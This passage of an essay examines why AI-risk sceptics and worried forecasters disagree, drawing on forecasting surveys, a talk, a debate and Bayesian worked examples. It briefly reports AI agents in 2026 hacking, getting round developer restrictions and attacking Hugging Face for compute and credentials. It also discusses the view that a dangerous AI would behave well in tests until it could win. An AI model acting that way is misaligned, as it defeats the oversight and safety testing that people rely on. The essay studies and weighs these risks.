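The METR question was the best one for reducing disagreement, but learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the narrowing would come from a "no" answer, because the worried group would become a little less worried if AI kept improving until 2030 without showing these abilities. Neither group's median member would learn anything about the risk from popular topics such as whether US economic growth averaged 4% a year or whether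 the US government required companies to test AI before releasing it.

Different expectations about the next few years therefore explain little of the gap. The groups did disagree, sometimes widely, about what would happen by 2030, but most of their disagreement about 2100 would remain even after they learned what had happened by then.

Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' median estimate would rise tenfold if superforecasters became worried, but wouldn't change if alignment researchers became less worried. The participants seem to have thought that if someone whose judgement they trusted had changed their mind, there must be good new evidence. But if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, the group may respond slowly even to good evidence.

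People also seem to be poor judges of what would change their minds. The worried group mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, although three of them had just lowered theirs because of the political reaction to GPT-4. They also estimated the chance of existential catastrophe if two AI disasters happened within three years, the second worse than the first. Their median estimate was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% when they spent about an hour on nearly the same question.

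### What has happened since

Most of the questions will stay open until 2030, but the one about mathematics has already been answered. It was whether AI would be responsible for solving an unsolved problem on David Hilbert's list, a Millennium Prize problem, or the Collatz conjecture. In November 2026 a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists.

The sceptics had thought such a proof by AI twice as likely as the worried group had, so underestimating AI's mathematical ability doesn't explain their scepticism. Neither group expected the proof to matter much for the risk. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk would be 0.12% with the proof and 0.10% without it, while the worried group's would be slightly lower with the proof.

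The question about disabling an AI is harder to answer. Its list of power-seeking behaviours includes hacking and getting round a developer's attempts to restrict the system, and OpenAI's agents did both in July 2026. OpenAI paused some tests and wiped the agents' messages that month, but people could reasonably disagree about whether this counts as trying to disable the system. If the answer is yes, both groups' estimates would rise and the gap between them would widen slightly.

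The METR question is still open. The agents that attacked Hugging Face targeted computing resources and login details, but answering yes would also require evidence that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown outside a test. Paul Christiano is one of the five alignment researchers, and his warning in September 2026 makes it less likely that he will soon halve his estimate.

### The next thousand years

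The sceptics and the worried participants disagreed less about when AGI would arrive than about what would happen afterwards. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

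The sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. A few important tasks might keep needing people for a long time, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots might improve more slowly than software, and an AI would need physical abilities to control physical resources. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of its cost or because they decided against it, compared with 4% from the worried group.

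Rosenberg and colleagues then asked about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes caused by AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When a bad outcome first happens | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
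| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median. The last row implies a 30% chance of a bad outcome for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group, a small gap given that their starting estimates differed by a factor of 250. This suggests that much of the disagreement is about speed. One sceptic said his view would be "substantially different" if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

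But the sceptics' 30% is also partly a result of the wider category, which counts a miserable world with eight billion people in it as a bad outcome, so it is not an estimate of extinction. For AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the sceptics' median was still 0.02%, compared with 12% for the other group. Nobody has shown that they can forecast a thousand years ahead, and most research on forecasting accuracy covers questions that resolve within two years.

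Timing matters to anyone deciding what to do now. If the danger is mostly centuries away, people have time to learn from smaller accidents and may never need to stop development, but they would not have that time if the danger is mostly before 2045. Some of the sceptics still considered their own low figures alarming, including one who wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### Where each side starts

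Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humans, after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, would be gone within 80 years. They assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that new technology takes longer to spread than its inventors expect. The worried group found it more extraordinary to claim that people would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent than they were, and pointed out that many large mammals had died out after humans arrived.

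Each group also thought the other's view depended on a long series of unlikely events. The sceptics listed everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and the worried group listed everything that would have to go right for it to survive. As with Carlsmith's premises, an outcome tends to look improbable when someone breaks it into steps.

The two groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The worried group was willing to follow an argument through several steps without having seen the result, while the sceptics wanted a demonstration because they thought real events rarely match theory. This fits the METR question, where evidence of dangerous abilities would have raised the sceptics' median tenfold.

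The way participants were recruited makes it hard to tell whether these habits of thought cause the disagreement. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, who are used to short-range questions, where assuming that little will change usually gives accurate forecasts. Many of the worried participants worked in a field that began with theoretical arguments. The groups therefore differed in profession and method as well as conclusion. Several of the worried participants also had good public forecasting records, so being good at short-range forecasts doesn't by itself make someone a sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues say they don't know why people prefer one way of reasoning to the other, and mention training, personality and social incentives as possibilities.

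### After a talk or a debate

People new to the debate change their minds more easily. On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares survey answers from 89 people before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

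| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer. Those who did were mostly the people who had heard least about the subject, which makes sense because the arguments were more likely to be new to them. The fall among experts comes from two people and could easily be chance.

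Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as people who didn't. Afterwards, they gave lower estimates than the others. Field's explanation would suggest the opposite. But everyone there had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, so they may differ from other people in ways that hide the usual pattern.

We also can't infer much from an audience that starts at 50.5% about how the talk would affect people who start at 1%. Respondents were told to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers both times. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and nobody checked whether the change lasted a week. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves.

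At a debate in Toronto on June 22, 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, while Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of three percentage points against the motion, which made LeCun and Mitchell the winners, although most of the audience still thought AI was a threat.

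A summary by Munk Debates (2023) says that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but the three-point swing is only the net change. It would have been the same if 10% of the audience had moved to LeCun's side and 7% to Bengio's. Other accounts give a swing of about six points and report that the voting system failed, so the organisers had to collect the final votes by email. If so, the whole swing may come from differences in who replied rather than from people changing their minds.

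These two evenings suggest that a live event can shift some people's views slightly, and that the direction depends on who is speaking, but they are poor evidence about which speakers were right.

### One incident, two conclusions

An event changes two people's minds by the same amount only if they agree about what it means. Events may therefore not settle the disagreements that argument can't, though people often hope they will.

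Suppose Anna and Ben both think there is a 5% chance that advanced AI will prove uncontrollable, which is odds of 1 to 19. Then some AI agents break out of a test and hack a company. Anna thinks such an incident is four times as likely if AI will prove uncontrollable as if it won't. Under Bayes' rule, she multiplies her odds by four to get 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. Ben thinks careless testing would produce such incidents either way, and that they are only 1.1 times as likely if AI will prove uncontrollable. His odds become 1.1 to 19, or about 5.5%.

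Anna and Ben began in agreement, learned the same fact and calculated correctly, yet they are now 12 points apart. If a second incident happened and they treated it as independent evidence, Anna would reach 46% and Ben 6%. Anna may feel that Ben is ignoring the evidence, and Ben may feel that Anna is panicking, but each is applying a view they held before the incident. People who see AI as an agent will tend to choose a ratio like Anna's, and people who see it as a tool, one like Ben's. LeCun's explanation of the 2026 break-ins, that the test environments leaked and oversight was poor, implies a ratio close to 1.

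The same reasoning applies when no incident occurs. Suppose Anna had thought an incident within a year was 80% likely if AI will prove uncontrollable and 20% likely if it won't. A year without one would lower her estimate that AI will prove uncontrollable from 5% to 1.3%. If Ben had put those two likelihoods at 55% and 50%, his estimate would fall only from 5% to 4.5%, so Anna would end the year less worried than Ben.

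People who agree on how strongly a piece of evidence points to danger can still move further apart if they start from different estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the median sceptic finished at 0.12% and the median worried participant at 20%. If both saw evidence they considered four times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, the sceptic would rise to about 0.5% and the worried participant to 50%. If they saw equally strong evidence of safety, the sceptic would fall to 0.03% and the worried participant to about 6%. The gap between them, initially about 20 percentage points, would grow to about 50 in the first case and shrink to about 6 in the second.

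Anna and Ben could make more progress by agreeing on a test in advance. For example, they might agree that a new AI system is half as likely to behave well in a properly sealed test if AI will prove uncontrollable as it is if AI won't. Ten such results, if independent, would divide both their odds by 1,024 and leave each of them below 0.03%. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject that ratio, because they expect a dangerous superintelligence to behave well until it is sure of winning. They would expect a clean result from a sufficiently capable machine almost as often whether or not AI will prove uncontrollable, so it would hardly change their minds.
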